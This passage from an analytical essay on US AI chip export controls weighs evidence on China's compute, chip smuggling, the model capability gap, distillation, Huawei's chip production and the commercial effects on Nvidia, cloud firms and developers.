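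The IFP and ChinaTalk figures for remote access probably imply different totals for China's compute, although the percentages are similar. If 1.2 million H100-equivalents are about a fifth of China's compute, the total is about 6 million, nearly a third more than IFP's estimate. Other researchers are even less certain. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) calculated that Chinese customers could be adding more than 60 per cent to China's compute by renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity.

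Two earlier ChinaTalk estimates of China's compute were much closer. One writer counted chips and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. The next day, a colleague's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated how much the country's AI services needed and got about 2.8 million. But the colleague already knew the first result and admitted to a lot of guesswork, so the match adds little confidence.

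### Smuggling and the people who look for it

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, traces restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases, shipments via Southeast Asia and companies with obscure owners. The sales that investigators can document individually are small. According to Tom's Hardware, the report documents Chinese institutions' purchases of 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, and $13.4 million of chips shipped through countries such as Vietnam and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. These records include only shipments whose paperwork names the chip, so smugglers can avoid appearing in them by listing the goods as "server".

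Trade statistics suggest much larger amounts of smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large and involves the product smugglers would be moving.

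In one of the largest American export-control prosecutions, the indictment alleges that a company bought at least $510 million of servers and sent them to China. When an export-control officer visited the company's Southeast Asian warehouse in December 2025, staff allegedly showed the officer dummy servers with stickers from the real ones. The case is still in court. Mint reports that the United States had only eight such officers worldwide in 2025. The government expected to have 20 by the end of 2026 and could have 65 a year later if Congress funds them.

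More enforcement could make smuggling look worse in the statistics, because officers who visit more warehouses will discover that more servers are missing. The remote access rule could also increase smuggling itself. Some people in the industry expect small data-centre companies with only Chinese customers to send their chips to China when they can no longer rent them out legally.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

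The usual estimate puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones, based on when American models reached the same test scores. IFP's analysis uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. A gap measured in months can mislead when the pace of progress changes. If American companies improve their models twice as fast, a six-month gap covers twice as much progress.

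*United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports ratings from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. But a joint US and UK assessment found that Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind the newest American models in hacking and other cyber skills. The gap therefore seems larger in at least one skill that matters to armies than in answering everyday questions.

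Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes it difficult to work out what the controls have achieved. IFP estimated that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute should produce a lead of about 13 months, and concluded that Chinese companies make up about half of that lead by distilling American models. Chinese engineers' skill, published research and errors in converting compute into months could also explain some of the missing six and a half months.

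American companies have direct evidence of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the practice as one way Chinese developers try to overcome the chip controls. The US government has also accused Moonshot of distilling American models and of training on restricted chips in Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded. Logs like Anthropic's can show that someone collected answers on a huge scale, but not how much those answers improved the resulting model.

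If distillation does recover half the lead, tighter chip controls will achieve less than the compute figures suggest. ChinaTalk estimates that the remote access rule could set back the growth of China's frontier compute about six months by the end of 2028. Each 10 per cent of rented compute that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay, so the estimate holds only if enforcement stops somewhat more than half of it. ChinaTalk warns that the effect on models is probably smaller than the effect on compute.

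IFP's figures allow a rough calculation of how much smaller. This assumes that the lead in months depends on the logarithm of the compute ratio, and that the 16-fold ratio counts China's rented chips. If China lost a quarter of its compute, the ratio would rise from 16 to about 21, and the lead would grow by about 1.3 months without distillation, or 0.7 months if distillation still let China recover half of the lead. If China lost a third, the lead would grow by about 1.9 months without distillation, or one month with it. The rule would also prevent future rentals, so its effect could grow over time. But on these assumptions, the United States would need several measures of this size to gain the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants.

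### Chinese chips and the claim that controls backfire

Huang's main objection to the controls is that they speed up China's chip industry. Market figures give this some support. In December 2025, TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to get about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. By August 2026, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) put their share at nearly 90 per cent. Huawei expected $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, and it has brought forward its next training chip by nine months, to early 2027.

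But a company can dominate a market and still produce far too little for it. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's chips will provide less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026. In congressional testimony, David Feith cites an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States. Even under assumptions very favourable to Huawei, including production of four million AI chips in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

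Experts disagree about what limits Huawei's production of AI processors. SMIC, which makes them, cannot buy the best lithography machines and is limited to a 7-nanometre process, several generations behind TSMC. Yet SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* argues that SMIC could make tens of millions of these processors a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Epoch considers memory the main obstacle. An AI processor needs *high-bandwidth memory*, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly, and the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024. Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times the Chinese supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

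Both findings can be right, because a processor without enough memory is of little use for AI. They depend on forecasts of how quickly Chinese factories improve, and Huawei keeps some of its production secret.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, relied less on Huawei's own figures. They used satellite images and public documents to estimate the capacity of Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia. They found that it had up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers, but only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, an American data centre. China can build and power the site, but it lacks the chips to match Colossus 2's computing capacity.

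The claim that export controls backfire is partly right, because Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia buy more from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. But controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips Huawei can make in response. Blocking chips while still selling China the machines would help Chinese chipmakers much more than the present combination does.

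Beijing's own choices also weaken the claim. China set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and restricted purchases of the H20 and H200 when Washington was willing to allow their sale. More American sales might have slowed Huawei's growth, but Beijing could have limited those sales to protect the company.

In the longer term, Chinese chip production could matter as much as American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the 2030 ratio of compute in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the looser of its two American policy scenarios, Chinese companies can rent compute through American cloud companies. In the stricter one, Washington stops smuggling, enforces the remote access rule and withdraws H200 licences.

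| American policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In Rhodium's figures, the United States has the same lead under strict controls and fast growth in Chinese production as under loose controls and slow growth. Rhodium assumes that the controls don't affect how fast Chinese production grows. If strict controls made it grow faster, as Huang claims, the United States would gain much less from them than the left-hand column suggests, but by these figures its lead would still be no smaller than under loose controls.

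### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can observe how much compute China would have had if it had been free to buy American chips after 2022. Chinese companies might have bought far more of them, but they have less money than American ones. Heffernan cites Goldman Sachs projections that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion on infrastructure in 2026 and China's about $102 billion, a ratio of 7.5 to 1. This suggests that China would have had less compute even without the controls. But the controls also affect spending, because a company that cannot get good chips has less reason to build data centres for them.

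The timing of the rules also makes their effect hard to judge. Companies stockpile chips when they expect a ban, so imports rise just before a control and fall just after it, even if total purchases hardly change. A developer may then use its stockpile for years. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 was therefore weak evidence of whether the 2022 controls had failed, especially as Nvidia had legally sold China the H800 until late 2023.

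American policy has also changed too often for a clean comparison, and each change coincided with changes in models, prices and Beijing's own restrictions.

The remote access rule may provide better evidence, because it has a known start date and affects some companies more than others. If enforcement is strict, developers that rented most of their chips should lose more compute than those that owned them. Researchers could check whether the renters release their next models later. They would need to know how much each company rented, though, and the companies have good reasons to hide it.

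### The effect on companies

Nvidia has lost most of its Chinese business. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Nvidia told investors it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, expected Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales to fall from 66 per cent in 2024 to about 8 per cent. Nvidia loses less revenue than these figures imply as long as other customers want every chip it can get from TSMC. If demand elsewhere fell, the loss would become more serious and Nvidia would have more reason to lobby against the controls.

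In the November rule, BIS also made it harder for chip factories to clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and phone makers such as Xiaomi. Phone makers are unlikely to build superintelligence, so some of the rule's commercial cost falls on trade it was not mainly meant to stop.

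American AI developers stand to gain if data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies lose those customers. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese companies rented about as much frontier compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The data centres would have to rent those chips to somebody else, and some may cut their prices. James Chai, a researcher in Singapore, told the Wall Street Journal that only American companies could match the Chinese demand. Aolani, a Singapore cloud company whose major Chinese customer is ByteDance, wants at least 70 per cent of its customers to be American by mid-2027.

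A control that slows Chinese developers can therefore also speed up American ones, by giving them the compute that China loses. This helps the United States in its rivalry with China, but American companies will also use the extra compute to compete with each other. In Gan's model, more compute for every company shortens the takeoff period, so the controls make development safer only if companies or the government use the longer lead over China to slow down.

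Chinese developers have responded partly by getting more from each chip. *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies (BOFIT), says the restrictions forced Chinese companies to concentrate on different aspects of AI development. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan attributes China's focus on efficient models and practical uses to limited compute, limited capital and Beijing's priorities. American companies also try to save compute, so the shortage probably strengthened an existing incentive. When Chinese developers publish their methods, American companies can apply them to far more chips.

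The shortage is also one reason Chinese companies publish their models' weights. Sam Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that these models run on American chips and cloud services. The remote access rule restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips, but a Malaysian or American company can still run a downloaded Chinese model on them. Other companies could run Alibaba's Qwen models on some of the chips that Alibaba has to give up.

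Efficient models also limit what the controls can achieve outside the laboratories. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that Chinese factories can collect valuable industrial data with open models that need relatively little compute. That data could give China an advantage in robotics and manufacturing even if the controls kept its largest models well behind. The American government would miss this advantage if it measured success only by the gap between frontier models.
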